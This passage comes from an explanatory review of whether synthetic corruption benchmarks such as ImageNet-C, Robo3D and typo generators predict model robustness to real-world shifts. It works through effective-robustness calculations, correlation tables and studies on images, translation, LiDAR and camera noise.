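4. Does an average leave out failures that should change the verdict on a model?

The table lists the answers expected from each view. Some entries apply a view's argument to a question that its supporters did not address directly.

| View | Natural data | Resemblance | Exposure | Averages |
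|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad average | Yes, if the corruptions are varied enough | Close enough for common faults | Generalization, if developers avoid training on the test corruptions | Little that affects a general comparison |
| Naturally different data | Not reliably, once clean accuracy is taken into account | No, because real changes also affect scenes and objects | Either, as long as accuracy on real data improves | Single corruptions that predict better than the average |
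| Realistic damage | Only where the causes match | Often not, so realistic damage will give different results | Partly exposure, which is no problem for a forecast | Differences in cause, strength and frequency |
| New damage | Familiar corruptions say little about unforeseen conditions | Beside the point in a test of generalization | Largely exposure, so scores should fall on new damage | Not the main concern |
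| Rare and worst cases | Perhaps for typical inputs, not for rare ones | Random draws will miss many dangerous cases | Exposure helps least with rare events | Yes, including the most harmful failures |

Experiments can largely answer the first three questions. The answer to the fourth also depends on the consequences of a mistake. One wrong answer in ten thousand may be acceptable in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but not in a car recognising stop signs.

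## Do corruption scores predict accuracy on naturally different data?

When many models are tested on both corrupted and naturally different data, those with high corruption scores usually also do well on the natural data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a better model tends to do better on every test, so two tests will agree to some extent even if they have nothing else in common.

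Earlier researchers had found a correlation near 0.95 between networks' accuracy on photographs with altered colours and how steady their predictions were across neighbouring video frames. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. When Taori and colleagues accounted for accuracy on unaltered images and used more carefully checked videos, the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.5. They also tested a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost 1 percentage point of accuracy when saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. On the video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

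### Calculating effective robustness

As a formula, the effective robustness of a model $f$ with accuracy $\text{acc}_1$ on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ on the shifted one is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy on the shifted data expected from an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 models trained on the usual ImageNet photographs without special measures for robustness. They converted each accuracy $p$ to $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the models then lie close to a straight line, and then fitted that line.

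The same calculation works for corrupted photographs. One ResNet-50 in the study had been through two kinds of data augmentation, AugMix and DeepAugment. Its clean accuracy was 75.8%, and its average accuracy over the corruptions was 58.3%. The published results imply a fitted line of roughly $\text{logit}(\beta)=1.41\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_1)-1.85$, so the steps are:

1. Convert the clean accuracy: $\ln(0.758/0.242)\approx 1.14$.
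2. Apply the line: $1.41\times 1.14-1.85\approx -0.24$.
3. Convert back to an accuracy: $1/(1+e^{0.24})\approx 44\%$.
4. Subtract this from the actual accuracy: 58.3% − 44% ≈ 14 points.

The network was therefore about 14 points more accurate on corrupted photographs than expected from its clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, its effective robustness was −0.1 points, so it did no better than expected there.

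Another ResNet-50, trained on defocus blur, was 1.3 points above the line on ImageNetV2 (its effective robustness), but it was too inaccurate to be useful in practice. It classified only 31.9% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version.

### The 2020 comparison

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including seven natural test sets, four of which are in the table. The third column shows how much of the variation among ordinary models clean accuracy explains. The last column shows the correlation between robustness to the average corruption and effective robustness on the natural data, excluding the ordinary models that define the line.

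| Test set | Contents | Explained by clean accuracy | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected by the original procedure | 100% | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Familiar objects in varied settings and positions | 95% | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 95% | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single frames from YouTube videos | 83% | 0.52 |

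Two more tests use the same videos but score each model on the worst of up to 20 similar frames around the chosen one. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.52. The seventh set, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the correlation was 0.02.

Taori and colleagues concluded that corruption scores at best weakly predict robustness to natural changes. That conclusion fits the ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet results better than the video results. The video correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation, while a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6%.

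Almost every model was within two points of the fitted line on ImageNetV2, leaving so little variation to predict that small measurement errors can hide a real relationship with corruption scores. Even if there is one, a corruption score would add little for someone choosing a model for such data, because clean accuracy already predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly.

Most training methods meant to improve robustness did little to improve it on any of the natural sets. Training on much more data helped more consistently, but the gains were small. The most accurate model, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

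### Some corruptions predict better than others

The next table shows the correlations for six individual corruptions, using the published image files.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Worst nearby frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
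| Colour saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Scores on images with altered brightness, saturation or blur predicted accuracy on new photographs much better than scores on noisy images did. Noise and compression scores were better predictors of consistency between video frames. No corruption score correlated highly with results on all the natural datasets.

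Using brightness scores alone to predict accuracy on natural data would be risky because, with dozens of corruptions and seven natural datasets, some correlations will be high by chance. The correlations also depend on how the tester applies the corruption. When corruptions were applied in memory instead of loaded from the files, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11 for brightness and from 0.40 to −0.07 for Gaussian blur.

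Fixing one weakness may not fix another, even when the two are correlated. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes was 0.3 points below the line on ImageNetV2, compared with 0.4 points for the ordinary version. The main exception was YTBB-Robust, where training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.3 points and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Perhaps compressed video frames contain similar damage, but Taori and colleagues did not establish the cause.

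### Artistic renditions and real blur

Taori and colleagues had circulated an early version of their results in 2019. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues used their own natural test sets to dispute its conclusion. One of these, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows the error rates of a ResNet-50 after different kinds of training.

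| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| About ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

AugMix combines simple image operations at random. DeepAugment passes each photograph through an image-processing network with disturbed internal values, which produces much stranger distortions. Together they lowered the error on renditions by 10.7 points without lowering the error on ordinary photographs, so clean accuracy cannot explain the gain. Speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor, lowered the error on renditions by only 1.8 points.

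Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Performance on artificial blur tracked performance on these photographs, and augmentation improved accuracy on real blur too. But when they trained networks on photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on shopfronts in France, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentation methods helped much.

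Taori and colleagues then added the renditions and the new augmentation methods to their own study. The ResNet-50 from the worked example was 10.2 points above the line on renditions, which confirmed the gain, but it had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions was 0.35 across all the models, and 0.76 within a narrower group whose robustness training did not involve adversarial examples.

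The two teams therefore disagree less about the measurements than about what to conclude from them. Corruptions and renditions both change an object's texture and fine detail, so a network that relies less on texture can do better on both. A photo of a French shopfront is clear but shows an unfamiliar design, and training on corrupted images does not teach a network what such shops look like.

### Six categories of corruption

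If a corruption score predicts best when the natural change affects the same features of a picture, a benchmark should cover many kinds of feature. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, turned this idea into a method. They started with 40 corruptions and trained one network on each. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one makes a network sturdier against the other. A clustering program then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five of these have a fairly clear theme:

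- spatial changes
- blurs
- changes of lighting
- fine-grained artefacts, which include noise
- colour distortions

The sixth is a mixed group.

To check the categories, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost under each corruption. The mean correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories. A model's loss under one kind of noise predicts its loss under another fairly well, but barely predicts its loss under, for instance, a change of lighting.

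They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and compared the models' average losses on each with their losses on five natural test sets.

| Categories covered | Corruptions per category | Total | Mean correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

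Covering more categories raised the correlation even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. When Laugros and colleagues changed the 12-corruption benchmarks so that some categories had many more corruptions than others, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. The average correlations for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P were both about 0.70 or less.

These correlations are much higher than most of those in the 2020 study, but the two sets are not comparable because Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy instead of effective robustness. They write that their models had comparable clean accuracy, yet the models ranged from ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on about a billion Instagram images. Taori and colleagues measured the accuracy of those two designs on clean photographs at 69.8% and 84.2%. Some of the correlation probably reflects the general quality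 of the models. This is likely for ImageNetV2, because clean accuracy predicts its results almost perfectly and the two older benchmarks correlated more strongly with them (0.86 and 0.92) than the broad new ones did (0.785).

The comparison between narrow and broad benchmarks is more reliable because it uses the same models throughout. The improvement from two categories to six is modest, about 0.05 for benchmarks of equal size. Still, it suggests that if a test already has Gaussian noise, adding a single blur or change of lighting would provide more information than adding both shot noise and impulse noise.

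A test that uses only noise covers one category out of six, and in the 2020 study its results had almost no relationship with effective robustness on new photographs. It can still measure how a model handles grainy pictures. Its results also correlated strongly (0.71) with steadiness between video frames, but adversarially trained networks, which do unusually well on steadiness, were often less accurate on the frames than ordinary networks.

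### Newer comparisons

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on the Cityscapes collection of street scenes to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. It compared their scores on artificially corrupted Cityscapes pictures with their scores on ACDC, a set of photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The correlation between the average scores was 0.76. For individual conditions, the correlation ranged from 0.87 for artificial and real snow to 0.27 for changed brightness and real night.

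Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that photographing such conditions is unnecessary, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same argument. But both rely on raw correlations, which can arise just because generally better models score higher on corrupted and naturally different data alike.

Yang and colleagues applied their method for improving robustness, described in the section on pixel noise, to six street-scene models. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

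| Model | Corrupted scenes, before | Real bad conditions, before | Gain on corrupted scenes | Gain in real bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 40.8 | 47.1 | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 36.2 | 43.0 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| DANet | 34.5 | 40.1 | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | 34.3 | 39.2 | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| CCNet | 34.0 | 41.5 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| GCNet | 33.1 | 36.3 | +3.5 | +3.8 |

Before the change, the two scores had a correlation of 0.92 across the six models, higher than the one Agnihotri and colleagues found. The gains in the two scores had a correlation of about −0.4, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models. On average, the method added 4.1 points on corrupted scenes and 0.9 in real bad conditions. It also lowered each model's score on clean scenes by 0.3 to 2.0 points, which may have limited the gain in real bad conditions. Even so, a company could have used corrupted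 scenes to choose well between these six models, but it would have greatly overestimated how much the method helps in real bad conditions.

Results are harder to interpret for models trained on huge web collections. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their six groups of tests included ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Ten times as much training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, but only about 0.5 points lower once they separated the effect of data from that of model size. These figures average all six groups, so they cannot show whether a good corruption score predicts a good score on renditions among models with the same clean accuracy. Models could also score well on both because web collections contain renditions and damaged pictures.

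Evidence from text is older and more limited. Taori and colleagues cite a 2018 machine translation study by Belinkov and Bisk, which found that robustness to artificial spelling errors gave only limited robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness may also be harder to calculate for text. Hendrycks and colleagues note that clean accuracy does not straightforwardly predict accuracy on different data in language tasks, so there may be no reliable baseline to measure from. For point clouds, no one seems to have compared corruption scores with accuracy on naturally different data yet. In 2021, Laugros and colleagues named 3D vision as a field where their method would be especially valuable, because natural test data are so expensive to collect there.

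### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would ask whether a corruption score improves a forecast that already uses clean accuracy. With $a$ for accuracy and $\rho_{\text{corr}}$ for effective robustness to corruptions, the forecast could take the form

$$\text{logit}(a_{\text{natural}})=b_0+b_1\,\text{logit}(a_{\text{clean}})+b_2\,\rho_{\text{corr}}$$

The researchers would estimate the three constants on some models and natural test sets, then predict the results for others. Corruption scores would be useful if the last term made these new predictions more accurate. If the term helped only on the data used to estimate it, the relationship would only describe results already seen, which may also be true of the correlation for brightness.

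The models should include current ones trained on web data, and pairs that differ in only one training method, like those of Yang and colleagues, to show whether a gain on corruptions brings a gain on natural data. The natural data should change one thing at a time, as the shopfront photographs did with country, year and camera, and should be recent enough that no model could have trained on it.

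Severity also has to vary. *CNS-Bench* (2025) describes a test with seven levels of contrast in which the ranking of models changed from level to level. An average over the levels hides these changes. Finally, the test sets must be large. With 10,000 photographs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of almost half a point, and many of the differences being measured are at most one or two points.

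## Does random damage resemble real damage?

For street-scene models, accuracy on artificial snow predicted accuracy in real snow well, but accuracy under changed brightness was a poor predictor of accuracy at night. An artificial corruption can be harder for a model than the damage it imitates, easier, or about equally hard but cause errors on different inputs.

### Spelling mistakes in machine translation

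*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), which Taori and colleagues cited, compared natural spelling errors with artificial ones. Belinkov and Bisk collected real misspellings from French and German Wikipedia edits and from essays by language learners. Wherever a word in the text to be translated had a misspelling in their collection, they substituted one. This changed 40% to 51% of the words, depending on the language. They made the artificial errors by swapping two letters in a word, scrambling its letters or replacing one letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

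They then trained a character-level translation model on either one kind of error or a mixture of several. The table shows its French-to-English results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
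| Scrambled words and keyboard typos | 39.2 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

Training on keyboard typos almost eliminated the harm from keyboard typos but did not reduce the harm from natural errors. The first row doesn't show that typos are harder than natural errors, because every word had a typo but only 41% of words had a natural error. The 36.0 in the last row is inflated because the training and test errors came from the same list of misspellings, so the model could memorize some of them.

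Of about 40 real German errors examined, roughly a third followed the sound of the word, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third left out a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of the artificial methods imitated sounds or dropped letters, which may explain why artificial errors were such poor training for real ones.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports a better result with a different mixture of errors. During training, 60% of the words were left clean, and each of four errors had a 10% chance: deleting a letter, inserting one, substituting one or swapping two. On test text with natural errors in 39% of the words, German-to-English BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3, which recovered half of the loss caused by the errors. The same training recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in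 Czech, and changed the scores on clean text by less than one point.

The two studies differ in more than the types of error. Karpukhin and colleagues used a newer kind of model and drew fresh errors on every pass through the training data, while Belinkov and Bisk used one fixed set of damaged texts. But Karpukhin and colleagues also tested the effect of each type by leaving out one at a time. Leaving out deletions cut the German gain from 10.9 points to 2.5, while leaving out swaps hardly changed it. Most of the gain therefore depended on deletions, which fits the many missing letters in the German sample. Substitutions alone lowered the score slightly, but leaving them out of the mixture also lowered it, by 3.1 points, so the types also seem to work in combination.

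The benefit was large only in texts with many mistakes. It was 3.4 points when 10% of the German words were misspelled and 0.2 points when 2% were. The training made no clear difference to translations of Reddit posts from English to French or from French to English. Spelling errors are not especially common in those posts, which differ from standard text mainly in slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique".

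### Typos modelled on typing

MulTypo, the typo generator that Zhao and colleagues introduced in October 2025, imitates slips of the fingers more closely. It works as follows:

1. Multiply the chosen typo rate by the number of words to get the number of typos.
2. Pick a word $w$ with a probability that grows with the square root of its length $|w|$:

$$P(w)=\frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v}\sqrt{|v|}}$$

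3. Pick a position in the word, never the first letter and more often a late one than an early one.
4. Replace, delete or swap a letter (28.25% each) or insert one (15.25%). Replacements and insertions use only the keys directly to the left and right.
5. Halve the weight of the chosen word, so that typos spread out, and repeat.

A nine-letter word is thus 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word.

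At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a naive version that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard layout. On average, English readers judged 10.00 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.79 of the 15 naive ones. MulTypo scored significantly higher in 11 of the 12 languages, all except Arabic. However, the instructions gave errors influenced by neighbouring keys as an example of natural typos, which may have biased the ratings towards MulTypo.

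Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with about 1 to 13 billion weights, on text with typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. The effects varied by task. On XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, typos in 10% of the words barely changed the Qwen models' average. On Belebele, a reading test, the same rate lowered their average from just over 50 to about 45. On MGSM, which contains school maths problems in several languages, their average fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at the 70% rate. Translation also got worse, more so into English than out of it.

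Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm reasoning most, but guessing distorts the comparison. As the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on XNLI and from 53.8% to 38.8% on maths. The drop was larger on maths, but XNLI has only three possible answers, so guessing alone scores about 33%. The model lost 56% of its above-chance score on XNLI and 28% on maths.

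Neither solved examples in the prompt nor instruction tuning made the models more robust, and language had a larger effect than either. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models' average score rose by 2% in English and fell by 12% in Russian, while the Qwen models' average fell by 6% in English and 18% in Bengali.

The most direct test of realism compared how errors from the naive version, MulTypo and real Wikipedia edits affected Gemma-3-4B. The table averages the published scores over the five tasks.

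| Share of words damaged | Naive typos | MulTypo | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.8 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| 40% | 40.3 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| 70% | 32.7 | 41.0 | 32.2 |

MulTypo's typos lowered the model's performance less than naive typos did. The same was true of Qwen3-4B in a separate comparison, though the difference was clear only on reading, maths and heavily damaged translations. In 13 of 15 comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, the real edits did more harm than MulTypo's typos, although their paper describes MulTypo's effect as lying between those of the naive typos and the real edits. At the higher rates, the naive typos came closer than MulTypo's to the effect of the real edits.

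This does not make naive typos a good imitation of real errors. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which is not a typing error. MulTypo never alters numbers, which probably helped the model on maths. The two kinds of noise may therefore have matched in harm for different reasons. Naive typos seem to be harder for models than finger slips, but finger slips are only one source of errors in real text. MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards, not touchscreens or autocorrect errors.

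### Lost beams, rain and snow

A LiDAR scanner on a car has a fixed number of laser beams stacked vertically, often 64 in an expensive model and 16 to 32 in a cheaper one. As each beam sweeps round, the scanner records a line of points. A hardware fault or an obstruction can wipe out a beam's whole line, as Awedat, Abidalrekab and colleagues explain in *SuperiorGAT* (2025), a study of how to fill in the missing lines.

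Losing whole beams is far more likely to erase a small object than losing the same share of points at random. Suppose two beams hit a distant pedestrian and each records ten points. If each point disappears independently with a probability of 25%, the chance of losing all 20 is $0.25^{20}$, or about one in a trillion. If each beam fails independently with the same probability, the chance is $0.25^2$, or about 6%.

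Simulations of missing whole beams can also be unrealistic. Awedat and colleagues hide only the height of each lost point and assume its other two coordinates are known, but a beam that returns nothing provides no coordinates.

Rain and snow remove points from a lidar scan and also add false ones, because raindrops and snowflakes reflect the laser. Independent dropout adds no points, even though stray points harmed some networks much more than missing ones did. It also doesn't simulate occlusion, which raised the average error on ModelNet40-C to 55%.

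Robo3D, a 2023 benchmark, covers more of these conditions. It simulates fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other scanners, incomplete echoes and a change of scanner, each at three levels of severity. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) retrained networks that label every point in a street scene and tested them on Robo3D's versions of two driving datasets. On nuScenes, seven networks averaged 74.8 on clean scans, where 100 means the predicted regions match the true ones exactly. Wet ground lowered the average by 1.6 points, missing beams by 11, snow by 20 and interference by 27. The severity levels are not matched across corruptions, so these results can't be used to rank how dangerous the conditions are on a real road.

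Abou Haidar and colleagues also tested the networks on real scans from Paris, some recorded in rain. The table shows scores for networks trained on the other dataset, SemanticKITTI. Lower is better for mCE and higher for the other scores.

| Network | Clean | Robo3D mCE | Simulated change of scanner | Real Paris scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 64.3 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 33.3 |
| SPVCNN | 65.3 | 100.3 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
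| Cylinder3D | 63.2 | 103.3 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| KPConv | 62.2 | 99.5 | 53.9 | 22.1 |
| HARP-NeXt | 65.1 | 105.9 | 50.6 | 18.8 |
| FRNet | 66.0 | 99.5 | 51.1 | 3.4 |
| CENet | 62.6 | 103.4 | 45.8 | 2.9 |

FRNet tied for the best corruption score but failed almost completely on the Paris data. The scanner is a likely reason, since the Paris scanner has 32 beams and the SemanticKITTI scanner has 64. When FRNet was trained on nuScenes, which uses the same scanner model as the Paris data, it scored 28.5 on the Paris data, close to the best network's 32.5. Robo3D includes a simulated change of scanner, but that lowered FRNet's score by only 15 points.

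The Paris scans differ from the training data in city, scanner and weather, so they are not a clean test of simulated weather. Rain also changed the scene in ways that adding raindrops to a dry scan does not reproduce. Some pedestrians carried umbrellas, which altered their shape, and standing water hid parts of the road.

Developers still rely heavily on simulation. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) train detectors on ordinary scans and on copies with simulated rain, snow, noise, extra points or missing points. They report an average gain of 4.0 points under corruption. The Paris results are a reason to check such a gain on real scans before relying on it.

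### Noise inside a camera

Noise in a real photograph begins at the sensor, which counts light particles. A pixel that receives $N$ particles on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next, so brighter pixels vary more. The electronics add "read noise" of roughly constant size. If $x$ is the true amount of light on a scale from 0 to 1, $c$ the average count at full brightness and $\sigma_r$ the read noise, the standard deviation of the measured light is

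$$\sigma_x=\sqrt{\frac{x}{c}+\sigma_r^2}$$

The camera then brightens the shadows with a tone curve, which is close to a square root, so the finished pixel value is roughly $v=\sqrt{x}$. This multiplies small errors by the slope of the curve, $1/(2\sqrt{x})$:

$$\sigma_v\approx\frac{\sigma_x}{2\sqrt{x}}=\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{x}}$$

In the finished picture, the noise from light particles is about the same at every brightness, and the read noise is strongest in the shadows. ImageNet-C's shot noise is instead strongest in the bright areas, because the benchmark applies it to the finished picture, where it grows with the pixel value as $\sqrt{v/c}$. Its Gaussian noise doesn't model the physics, but it varies with brightness in a way that is closer to the real pattern.

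Random pixel noise does not imitate what a camera does after its sensor records an image. The camera reduces noise, adjusts colours and usually compresses the file, which smooths the noise and spreads it across neighbouring pixels. These steps could greatly affect a network, as light JPEG compression did in the saved ImageNet-C files. A photo of a dim scene can be blurred as well as noisy, because the camera may keep its shutter open longer.

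### Tests with real cameras

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a camera to produce real image damage. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them at different light sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures, with the ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. They then trained a ResNet-50 further in several ways and compared its accuracy on three test sets.

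| Further training with | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same plus simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| All of these plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing, flipping and real-camera photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy by almost six points on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C and lowered it by about one on the real photographs of ImageNet-ES. Adding real photographs to the training data raised accuracy by six points on ImageNet-ES and by less than one on ImageNet-C. Belinkov and Bisk found a very similar pattern for spelling errors.

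Other results from the same study are more favourable to artificial damage. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 61.4% over the manual camera settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The augmented model had also learned from a larger image collection, so the augmentation may not explain the whole difference. But the further training in the table used only about 1,000 original pictures, which may be too few to show what these methods can do. Some of the photographs are also so dark or bright that the object is hard to make out, and no training could recover it.

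Photographing a screen creates its own problem because screens, unlike most objects, give off light. ImageNet-ES Diverse, described in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), therefore contains 192,000 photographs of targets that give off no light, taken under a wider range of lighting. The set was used to test Lens, a program that picks the camera settings at which a model is most confident.

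In November 2026, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues reprinted 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four ways for *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 models.

| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
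| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

With the same camera and lamp, a larger print raised accuracy by 32 points, so much of the "real" damage must have come from the printing and framing rather than the light or camera settings. The 21-point advantage of Lens also disappeared. Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the original photographs were so much harder, though the originals looked darker and blurrier than their own.

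The benefit of training on artificial damage also seemed to depend on the set-up. With automatic exposure, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment got 64% of the small prints right in the wide view, compared with 20% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On the large prints the two were almost equal, at 71% and 70%. This training apparently helped with the real loss of detail, although 20 pictures are too few for a precise estimate.

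### Matching the strength of the damage

A fair comparison of real and artificial damage also requires both to be equally strong, and the usual severity levels do not ensure this. Becker and colleagues sort damage by its appearance and by where it arises (the environment, the lens or sensor, image processing, or data transfer). They measure its strength separately by comparing each damaged picture with the clean original.

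Measurements of the ImageNet-C corruptions show that different corruptions with the same severity number can change pixels by very different amounts. At severity 3, the root-mean-square change in pixel value is roughly 0.05 for JPEG compression, 0.08 for defocus blur, 0.16 for Gaussian noise and 0.24 for fog. Elastic stretching changes the pixels more at severity 1 than at severity 5. A larger change does not necessarily make an image harder to classify, since fog can alter every pixel and still leave an object easy to recognise.

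Becker and colleagues also apply 16 simulated camera and system failures to a standard set of photographs and find that some make an object detector fail abruptly, unlike the usual corruptions. Because these failures are simulated, they add to the range of artificial damage but don't show how closely it matches damage from a faulty camera. The method of measuring the strength of the damage needs a clean copy of each picture, which ordinary photographs of bad conditions don't have.

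Paired data would provide a clean copy of each damaged photograph. A researcher could fix a camera in front of real objects, photograph them in good light and then in dim light, and add artificial noise to the good photographs at the strength measured in the dim ones. Repeating the good photographs would show how much the models' answers vary without any damage. Comparing the models' performance on the noisy and dim photographs would then show whether the artificial noise is too hard or too easy a test.

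Equal accuracy on real and artificial noise would not prove that the two match. If a model got 70% of the objects right in each version of the photographs and its errors were unrelated, it would get only 9% of the objects wrong in both ($0.3\times0.3$). If the artificial noise were a perfect substitute, the overlap in errors would be as high as between two real photographs of the same dim scene. The researcher would also need to check whether the models rank in the same order on both versions, and whether training on the artificial version improves accuracy on the real one.

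For text, volunteers could type messages without autocorrect and then mark what they had meant to write. LiDAR is harder because traffic never repeats exactly. Parking a scanner beside one street in dry weather and in rain would at least keep the city and equipment the same, unlike in the Paris comparison.

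## Does a good score show generalization or earlier exposure?

A model that scores well even on realistic corruption may have been trained on the same kind of corruption. For example, a tester who used only keyboard typos would have wrongly concluded that Belinkov and Bisk's translation model, which was trained on such typos, was robust.

A network can see the test corruptions during training in three ways. Developers may add noise to the training pictures on purpose. They may use other augmentations whose results happen to look like the test corruptions. Or they may train on pictures from the web, where noise and blur are common, without knowing exactly what the collection contains. The ban on training with ImageNet-C's corruptions covers only deliberate exposure.

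### Noise training that did not carry over

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained each copy on one type of distortion and tested it on all of them. The copies outperformed people on the distortions they were trained on. But a copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people.

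Networks trained on a wider range of distortions still did poorly on noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on all their distortions except uniform noise and another on all except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on the eight distortions it was trained on, but got only 11% to 14% right on the noise left out of its training. Guessing gets about 6% right, and a network trained on that noise gets more than 70%.

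### Noise training that did

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported a more hopeful result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They further trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ordinary photographs, with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch. A standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and clean accuracy barely changed (76.1% to 75.9%).

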